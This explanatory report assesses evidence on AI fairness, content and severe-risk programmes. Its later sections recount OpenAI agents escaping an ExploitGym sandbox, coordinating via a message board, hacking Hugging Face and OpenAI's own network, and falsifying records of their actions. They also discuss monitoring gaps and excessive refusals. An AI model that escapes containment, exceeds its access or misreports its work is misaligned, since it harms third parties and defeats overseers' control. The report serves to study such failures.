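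The EU's code of practice shows how a legal list can determine which harms companies must assess. Developers of general-purpose models can follow the voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of additional risks that companies could consider. The final code, from July 2025, requires signatories to assess four named risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A company could still include large-scale discrimination, but it would have to decide for itself that the risk was systemic.

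This difference seems to matter, since OpenAI covers manipulation in its document for regulators but not in its own severe-risk framework. If the drafters had kept discrimination among the named risks, OpenAI would probably have had to cover that for regulators too. The manipulation example is better evidence that the code influenced a document than that it influenced anyone's daily work.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on any of this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors has since outlined a version that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*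 (2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Crowell & Moring expects them to press for laws on both frontier safety and civil rights, with uncertain results under a Republican president (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster, because Democrats also took full control of six more state governments (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

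### Governments have signalled that bias matters less

Governments also influence companies through what they test and buy. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new remit covers severe harms and part of content policy but not fairness, so reducing stereotypes does not help a developer do well in the institute's tests.

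The American change went further, because officials gave "bias" a different meaning. Wired reported in March 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from its standard agreement with outside researchers, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. In June, the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

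The following month, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms, the supplier may have to pay for shutting the model down. The order applies to government purchases and does not forbid companies from testing for discrimination. But it criticises the manipulation of "racial or sexual representation" in a model's output. A developer that adjusts an image generator so that the prompt "an engineer" does not always produce a man might reasonably worry about losing federal customers.

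An employee told Reuel and colleagues about downplaying bias, which is a little direct evidence that the political climate affects companies. Anthropic's prominent tests for political even-handedness also fit the order, though a company with customers on both sides of politics has a commercial reason to run such tests anyway. This evidence doesn't show that companies stopped testing for discrimination.

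### Reputation, customers and liability

Content failures are the easiest for outsiders to see. Anyone can share a screenshot of an offensive answer, and readers need no statistics to understand it. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where that made no sense. Within days of the complaints, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. An attempt at fairness had caused an embarrassing content failure, which may have made other companies more cautious about similar adjustments.

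Interviews with practitioners provide reasonable evidence that companies fear this kind of publicity. This fear may give content policy a larger budget than fairness, but that is only an inference, since companies publish neither figure. Content problems can also be quicker to fix, as the suicide risk was at the imagined jobs website.

Discrimination is usually much harder for the affected person to detect. The imagined screening tool rejects 65 of every 100 women, but it would reject only about 50 if it treated them at the men's rate. The additional 15 or so women can't tell who they are, because each woman sees only her own result. Researchers found the health care algorithm's bias against Black patients by comparing groups.

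Companies face pressure from customers over discrimination. The customer is often a business that could be sued, and banks and hospitals care a good deal about trust. An interviewee at a small hiring company told Wang and colleagues that the company would not win customers without the trust of underserved communities and small businesses. This pressure probably depends on whether the customer can measure the problem or would have to pay for it.

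A company can't lose more than it has, so its owners may have too little incentive to prevent severe harms. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. For example, a developer worth $100 billion might have a model with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the owners can lose only the value of the company, so their expected loss is at most $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $300 million a year would benefit society but lose the owners money.

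The calculation based on share value is sound, but it is not evidence of how companies behave, and it applies only to the very largest harms. A large developer could pay the damages from an attack that killed 60 people, so the prospect of lawsuits would influence it much as it influences makers of other products. Executives may also fear bankruptcy, prison or their own deaths more than the calculation suggests.

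Liability explains the published rules poorly as a main motive. Developers set formal thresholds, and sometimes delay their own work, for harms so large that they could never pay for them. A company concerned mainly with liability would do little about such harms. Developers may be acting on beliefs held inside the company or hoping to avoid stricter laws. They may also make these promises because they are easy to make, since each company writes its own framework and largely decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold.

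## Do fairness and content programmes reduce harm?

Some fairness and content programmes have measurably changed how products behave. Very few studies have checked whether fewer people came to harm as a result, and most research on these programmes covers only what companies say they do.

Evidence about a programme can stop at any of four levels. It may show that a company adopted a process, changed a product, changed the system's measured behaviour, or reduced the harm people suffer. The table applies these levels to the imagined jobs website, whose assistant showed fewer engineering jobs to women.

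| Level | What the evidence shows | On the jobs website |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The company adopted a rule, a role or a test | Staff must compare men's and women's CVs before launch |
| Product | The company changed what it offers | Engineers retrain the assistant |
| Behaviour | The system gives different results when measured | Matched CVs bring up nearly the same jobs |
| People | Fewer people suffer the harm, or they suffer less | More women get interviews for engineering jobs |

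Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. Staff could run the CV test and file the result without acting on it. Retraining could close the gap for women's names but not for CVs that mention maternity leave. Even fair suggestions won't help if employers keep rejecting the women who apply.

### Most of the evidence is about processes

Of the 161 industry studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two used controlled experiments. The review left out audits that only test a product, but its count still shows that researchers have hardly ever compared teams that use a fairness tool with similar teams that don't.

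Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same people again in 2023, which is one of the better designs in the review. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. A change of sample can't explain this result because the participants were the same, but it is still a finding about opinions.

Executive surveys are larger but have the same limitation. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,221 people in 70 countries. They found that 85% were putting responsible AI into practice, up from 52% in 2022, while the share with fully mature programmes had risen only from 16% to 25%. Many had policies and training but little testing. BCG offers its own testing tools, so it has some interest in finding a shortage of testing.

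BCG also cites a 51% rise in 2025 in incidents listed by the AI Incident Database, which tracks harms and near misses. This seems closer to measuring effects on people, but the count depends on how many people use AI and how many cases become public. If AI use had doubled that year, a 51% rise would mean about a quarter fewer incidents per use.

Knowing that a company has a fairness process also tells us little about what its staff measure. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners in 23 countries. Teams cleaned and rebalanced their data, but they did not consistently check how this affected fairness, and they often prioritised deadlines, performance and missing features over it.

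Vague requirements contribute to this. The researchers quote a rule that a loan system must treat applicants fairly whatever their financial background, which leaves a developer with nothing to measure. One team could aim for equal approval rates and another for equal error rates, and achieving both is often mathematically impossible. Two companies could therefore both report that they test for fairness but mean different things.

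### Face analysis improved after a public audit

In an audit study, researchers give a product inputs that differ in a known way and compare the results. This doesn't require the company's code or cooperation.

In May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. The software guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The researchers used pictures of members of parliament, chosen to roughly balance men and women, and lighter and darker skin. They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018.

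Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), a study of the publicity's effects. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. For each product, the table gives the difference in error rates between the group it handled worst, nearly always darker-skinned women, and the group it handled best.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
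|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall accuracy also improved, so these companies did not have to choose between fairness and performance.

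The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because nobody tested them in 2017, so they may also have improved, from an even worse start. The named companies might also have released better software without the audit. Still, publicity probably caused a good part of the improvement, since the largest gains came for the group that the audit had highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates.

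The improvement applied only to guessing a person's gender. The American standards agency NIST later tested 189 face recognition algorithms, including many that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Some of those wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Guessing gender more accurately does not prevent these wrong matches, which can lead police to the wrong suspect.

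The re-audit also shows why it matters who measures the errors. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women after its update, while the outside researchers found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

The fix raised a consent problem. To make its training data more varied, IBM collected photographs from the website Flickr of people who had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

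### Meta's housing adverts reach a more balanced audience

An advertiser can ask Meta to show a housing advert to everyone in a city, and Meta's software may still show it mostly to white users because it predicts that they are more likely to click. The United States sued Meta over this and settled in June 2022. The settlement required Meta to build a system to correct the imbalance and to pay a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

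Meta's system compares the people who are seeing an advert with the users the advertiser chose to target, weighted by how many adverts of any kind those users have recently seen. If a group is underrepresented among the people seeing the advert, the system raises the advert's bid in the automatic auctions for that group's attention, or lowers it for overrepresented groups. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

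The settlement measures the remaining imbalance, which it calls variance, as follows:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of the eligible audience − share of the advert's views|

Suppose the eligible audience is 42% Black and 58% white, but 62% of an advert's views come from Black users. The variance is half the sum of the two 20-point gaps, or 20%. Meta would have to shift a fifth of the views from Black to white users to match the eligible audience.

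In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help. They ran pairs of identical adverts but labelled one in each pair as a housing advert, which switches the correction on. They advertised golf, hair products, university courses, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because Meta may reject a real housing advert that lacks the label. Each advert ran for a day on a $20 budget, to audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records. There were 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure gender, so the advertising cost at most $1,440.

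Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the correction. The correction brought it below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

Outsiders can't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the audiences of the corrected adverts. This may make the corrected adverts look closer to the target than they were. The result still seems sound, because the correction made the audiences for golf and hair-product adverts more similar.

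The correction also reduced the number of people adverts reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advert, both groups saw it less often. This is called levelling down, which means reducing inequality by giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) warns that Meta could meet its targets this way. Imana and colleagues tested a different method, splitting the advertising budget between groups, and reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

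Another weakness of the targets is that they count views, so an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would pass as perfectly balanced. They also count every advert above a minimum size equally. Meta may miss the 10% target for race on 19% of larger adverts. Using data on political adverts, Imana and colleagues estimate that if Meta chose the largest 19%, about 79% of all views would go uncorrected. They did not find that Meta does this.

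Guidehouse, the outside reviewer that Meta pays under the settlement, found that in one four-month period 81.3% of housing adverts had a variance by race of 10% or less, just above the target of 80.1%. Guidehouse also confirmed compliance for May to August 2024. But it relies on totals that Meta supplies and runs no adverts of its own, so the paired experiment is better evidence that the system works.

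Meta also applies the system to adverts for jobs and credit, where the settlement sets no targets. Imana and colleagues tested it with the hair-product advert. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience without any correction, 55–60% when the advert carried a job or credit label, and 43–44% when it carried the housing label. The system made a large difference only for housing, where a court could enforce the targets.

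The Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. If enforcement explains the difference, results for housing adverts should now start to move back towards those for job and credit adverts. Anyone with a modest budget could repeat the paired test to check this. Neither result shows whether more Black families found homes, because that would require following people from the advert to the lease.

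### Lenders find fairer models when they search properly

The companies in the face-analysis audit found that they could make their systems fairer and more accurate at once. Fair-lending units routinely check for models that do both, and interviews by Black and colleagues suggest that whether a lender finds one depends on how thoroughly it searches.

Lenders usually look for a fairer model by removing one input at a time, which produces only 40 alternatives for a model with 40 inputs. If a customer's postcode and shopping habits both carry information about race, removing just one may barely change the gap between racial groups, because the other remains. The few lenders that build thousands of candidate models can change many things at once, so they have a better chance of finding a fairer model that predicts almost as well.

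Lenders also disagree about which gaps require a search. One interviewee's institution considered the risk of discrimination low if a model's predicted default rates matched past rates for each group, for example 12% for Black borrowers and 8% for white borrowers. That approach is reasonable if the past rates reflect people's ability to repay, but much less so if Black borrowers defaulted more often because earlier lenders had charged them higher interest rates.

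Many lenders avoid using data on race at any stage of building a model, even to make it fairer, because they fear that a court would treat using it as discrimination. This limits the search further, because it rules out methods that researchers generally consider more effective.

These interviews are good evidence that lenders have processes and that some replace a model as a result. An outside supplier who worked with insurers saw no regular bias testing among them and thought they would test only if the law required it. But the interviews can't show how many more people got loans. Lenders could work this out from their own records by comparing approvals for each group before and after they replaced a model. They would also need to check repayments, since a loan that ends in default may leave the borrower worse off.

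### Chatbots that avoid racist language can still judge people by dialect

A chatbot asked to describe Black people will probably say something neutral or flattering. Researchers therefore also test for covert bias, where a model treats people differently because of a cue such as dialect, even when race isn't mentioned.

The method comes from matched-guise experiments in linguistics, in which listeners hear the same speaker use two dialects and judge each recording as if it came from a different person. With a language model, researchers use pairs of texts that mean roughly the same thing, such as "She be working late", in African American English, and "She usually works late". They then compare how strongly the model associates each writer with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

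*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that Hofmann and colleagues found a large difference between how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded to a named race and how they responded to dialect. When a prompt named a race, the models gave bland or positive descriptions, but African American English still brought out negative associations. OpenAI had trained both models with human feedback, which seems to have removed the prejudice that people could easily see.

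Those models are now old, but the problem still appears in later research. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested judgements about housing in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and found covert bias related to both race and the variety's prestige.

The association was measured in the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, which a user never sees, so it could exist without ever appearing in a chatbot's replies. But if a letting agency used the model to score applicants, a small difference in probability could change who gets a viewing.

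Models can still show explicit bias after training. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared standard German with seven regional dialects, including Bavarian. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits and showed the same bias in decisions about them. The bias was stronger when the prompt called someone a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race, which causes public scandals, and given much less attention to dialect.

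Attempts to reduce covert bias have had partial success. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) used tweets with the same intent in standard and African American English to study a model given extra training meant to make it judge both dialects the same way. The average gap shrank for some traits when the model judged one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when it saw both tweets together. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, and that problem remained even after safety training.

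Employers and landlords usually choose between applicants, so the side-by-side result is probably more relevant. A developer that tested only single texts would overestimate how much its training had achieved.

Other researchers try to correct bias without retraining the model, by changing its instructions or having several copies of it work on an answer. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) warns that the benefits may not carry over to other models or tasks, and that the methods can move a bias somewhere else instead of removing it. All this work measures behaviour in experiments, so it doesn't show how many tenants or job applicants a biased model has turned away, or how many a better one would help.

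### OpenAI reports better answers about suicide

Content programmes have had fewer outside tests of this kind, but OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on one serious problem. In August 2025, while facing the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It said it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

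OpenAI then began to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The company said this model followed safety guidelines more consistently.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

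Small detection errors could change this number a lot. If OpenAI's detection wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false positives. The company says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

OpenAI measured its new GPT-5 model's answers about suicide and self-harm in three ways.

| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Claimed result | Who judged |
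|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in real use | Earlier version of GPT-5 | About 65% fewer that fell short of OpenAI's rules | OpenAI |
| 630 responses in difficult conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | 52% fewer undesired answers | Clinicians working with OpenAI |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | Earlier version of GPT-5 | 91% followed the rules, up from 77% | Automated system |

In the automated evaluation, failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, which is close to the estimate for real use. OpenAI also said that its newest models were more than 95% reliable in a separate set of long, difficult conversations.

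The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Random disagreement would usually hide a real improvement rather than create a false one, so it isn't a strong reason to dismiss the result. A shared bias would be more serious. Some clinicians in OpenAI's network helped write ideal responses, and all three measures depend on OpenAI's view of a good answer. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response.

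OpenAI also published the 65% reduction without the starting rate. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people received one important response a week. If 10% of those responses were poor before the change, the weekly number of poor responses would fall from 120,000 to 42,000. If 1% were poor, it would fall from 12,000 to 4,200. Both reductions would be worthwhile, but the number of people still getting a poor response would differ tenfold.

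IBM's face-analysis figures are a good reason to want an outside check. Independent clinicians could write test conversations, run them on old and new models, and rate the answers without knowing which model produced them. Only OpenAI can measure real use, so outsiders would need either access to a protected sample or a reviewer with better data than Meta gave Guidehouse.

Improvements do not necessarily last. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave worse responses than earlier models in some conversations about suicide, so a result from October 2025 is weak evidence about a model released a year later.

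A perfect score for following the rules would not show whether fewer people die. At roughly the world average of 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a group of 800 million would have about 72,000 a year without any effect from a chatbot. If better answers prevented 100 of these deaths, the change would be far too small to see in national statistics. A company that introduces a safeguard in some places before others could instead compare helpline calls between them, or follow up with users in both who agree to it. This would not count deaths, but it would measure something much closer to the harm than a score for following the rules does.

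### Safeguards can fail harmless users

A model refuses excessively when it declines reasonable requests because they resemble dangerous ones. A nurse who asks about a fatal dose may need the answer to keep a patient safe, and a novelist may want help with a character who considers suicide. A developer can make its content results look better by having its model refuse more of these requests, just as Meta can make its adverts more equal by showing fewer of them.

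The problem of false alarms is worst for rare dangers. Of 800 million users, 1.2 million may be at risk. A filter that identified 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would find about 1.1 million people at risk and flag nearly 8 million who were not. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect enough of the real cases.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the chatbot does next. Most people will forgive a chatbot for mentioning a helpline they don't need or taking longer to answer. Ending the conversation or refusing medical information is much worse. A company can therefore use a sensitive filter to trigger a gentle response and keep refusals for clearer cases.

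Published figures can make these drawbacks hard to judge. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, which suggests that the earlier model blocked many it could have answered. But this figure, like OpenAI's 65%, is a relative change, which means little without the original rate.

Content programmes also disadvantage some groups more than others. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that automated systems for detecting harmful content disproportionately flag African American English. Training-data filters also remove more text in this dialect, which leaves models with fewer ordinary examples of it to learn from. Later in training, developers often use a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. Researchers found that reward models were on average about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and steered conversations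 towards white mainstream English.

A content programme can therefore create the unequal treatment that a fairness programme is supposed to prevent, and an overall error rate can hide it. For example, a filter might check a million harmless messages, 100,000 of them in African American English. If it wrongly blocks 6% of those and 2% of the rest, its overall error rate is only 2.4%, even though it blocks messages in the dialect three times as often. The company could find this difference before launch by running the same harmless messages through the filter in both varieties of English.

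## Do programmes against severe harm reduce it?

Programmes against severe harm have led companies to restrict models, interrupt training and build safeguards that take far longer to defeat than earlier ones. There is no direct evidence that these programmes have prevented a catastrophe, and there probably can't be any yet. The worst known failure happened during one of OpenAI's own safety tests.

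### Four years without a catastrophe rule out very little

By 30 November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, nobody had publicly traced a pandemic or similar disaster to an AI model. Good safeguards or luck could explain this.

Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe, p, is the same every year and that the years are independent. Then:

probability of four years without a catastrophe = (1 − p)⁴

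At 95% confidence, the record rules out any value of p that would make four quiet years less than 5% likely. The boundary is one minus the fourth root of 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Four quiet years therefore rule out only annual probabilities above about 53%. If the annual probability were 40%, there would still be a 13% chance of four quiet years. It would take 29 quiet years to rule out an annual probability of 10%, and 299 to rule out 1%.

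It is harder still to show that a programme reduced the risk. If safeguards had cut the annual probability of a severe harm from 2% to 1%, the chance of four years without one would have risen only from 92% to 96%, so four such years would be little evidence that the safeguards worked.

The assumption of a constant probability is also doubtful. Models in 2023 could not find and exploit security holes as Astra can, so the absence of severe harm in the early years is weak evidence about the danger now.

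Even the count of zero depends on how severe harm is defined. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) cites a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that publishes the index and works on large-scale risks from technology, also says journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that a human had made the final decision. Most companies' thresholds for severe harm don't cover a strike under human command, regardless of the death toll.

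Evidence about people, the last of the four levels used to judge fairness and content programmes, is therefore unavailable for now. The available evidence comes from tests of safeguards, near misses and companies' decisions.

### A laboratory trial leaves the size of the risk open

A safeguard can only prevent harm that the model would otherwise have made more likely, and that amount is uncertain too. The best direct evidence on biological weapons comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models.

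Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But so few people succeeded that a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate more than half the time. When the researchers combined the results of the separate tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced a novice's chance of success by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

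Newer models may help more than those used in the trial. The trial also involved novices, and a trained biologist stuck on one difficult step might benefit much more than someone who has never grown cells. Because the trial used models more than a year older than Anthropic's best model of September 2026, it neither confirms nor refutes the company's judgement that this model had reached CB-1, the lower of its two weapons thresholds.

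### Safeguards take longer to break, but they still break

Tests of safeguards give clearer results. The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a general way round a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. For biological misuse, the experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the second's. Yet they eventually succeeded against every system they tested, and the strength of safeguards varied between companies and between kinds of request.

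Safeguards that take an expert a working day to bypass are enough to deter a curious teenager but probably not a well-funded group. If the first person to succeed publishes the method, others can bypass them almost immediately. But the company can then fix the weakness, and it may notice an account that spends hours probing its model, so a timed test may understate the protection in real use.

A determined user who is blocked by one company's safeguards may also switch to another company's model. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the cyber abilities of OpenAI's models. People can download an open model and remove its safeguards. A company can therefore make its own product much safer while reducing the total risk only a little.

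### A safety test turned into a real attack

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security holes in software. OpenAI ran the test on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. It placed each agent in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer, to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents could all fetch software from the same internal store, and some learnt to use it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

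The table draws on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and the company's shorter account.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note in the store asking others for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the store | An internal team saw some of this around the same time |
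| 27 June | Some scanned the internal network and triggered an alert | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy activity put the store out of service | Took it offline, fixed some flaws and restarted the cyber tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
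| 16–17 July | | Asked Hugging Face, which had disclosed an attack, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research network | Investigated an alert, stopped the test, linked its agents to the attack and disclosed this |

OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion to recognise its own agents as the likely attackers, and Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew about it. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used publicly exposed passwords to get into other companies' services. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

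Two people from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

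Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete, but they rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

The two accounts differ somewhat on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly seeking information about how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate correct answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

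### Several controls were missing or switched off

OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards for the test, as developers often do when they measure a model's capabilities. Its main monitoring system was also not running on these evaluations, although monitoring a model need not make it worse at the task.

That system checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI already used it for many of its largest training runs and for most internal coding by agents. The company says the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The evaluation also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later OpenAI test, the usual ChatGPT set-up reduced the agents' tendency to attack computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

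These estimates are encouraging, but OpenAI made them itself, with hindsight. It made its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour after it knew what to look for, and the next incident may look different.

The isolation also had weaknesses. Many sandboxes used the same password for the software store, and the store could reach the internet. Agents used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the store's developer had known about, so OpenAI could not have fixed them in advance. But it could have put further barriers behind the store, and it now recommends several independent controls for each danger.

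The failures of communication are harder to excuse. OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff had seen the message board by 27 June, but OpenAI says its importance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July. They dealt with what looked like compromised software and let the tests restart. A better monitor would have been of limited use if the leaders had not understood its warning either.

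The independent investigation can't show how well OpenAI's controls would have worked. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal starting date as 26 June, but almost all the records they read came from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the earlier training incidents, the company's response and its planned repairs. They worked at OpenAI for six days, unpaid, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

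In about 7% of the evaluated records, an agent had falsified something about its own actions, always on a small scale. A monitor that relied on the list of commands could miss this. OpenAI found that the models wrote very openly about such deception in their chains of thought, which is a good reason to monitor those too, as long as models keep doing so.

The attack was a near miss by the usual definitions of severe harm, and there have been others. METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the most serious. A rising count would be hard to interpret, since companies are using more agents and looking harder for misbehaviour. But investigators can learn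 from a single incident which control failed, and they can't learn that from four uneventful years.

### Companies have restricted models and paused training

Companies' decisions are the best evidence that these programmes have effects beyond producing documents, especially decisions that delayed a company's work or reduced its sales. Companies made some of these decisions because of a test result and others only after something had gone wrong.

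In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required them whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold. The safeguards were meant to stop people from using the model for catastrophic harm and to protect its files from sophisticated criminals or terrorists. Anthropic had begun preparing them while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't require them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

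In this case, a rule clearly changed a release before any disaster. It is much less clear how much harm the safeguards prevented. The biology trial of models from around the same time found no firm evidence that the models helped novices.

OpenAI was similarly cautious with Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached OpenAI's top level for cyber risk. It tightened its monitoring of Astra without waiting to confirm the rating. When it released Astra in September, it limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers and gave ordinary customers a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

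Most of OpenAI's pauses followed failures. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, in July, the company stopped internal access to a model built for very long tasks after staff saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to write new tests.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI said the work had caused significant cost and delay.

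The company also changed its rules for responding to alerts. On 27 June, the on-call staff had let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

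These controls did not prevent another escape. In September, about a month after OpenAI announced its new rules, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and it again paused training of its most capable models.

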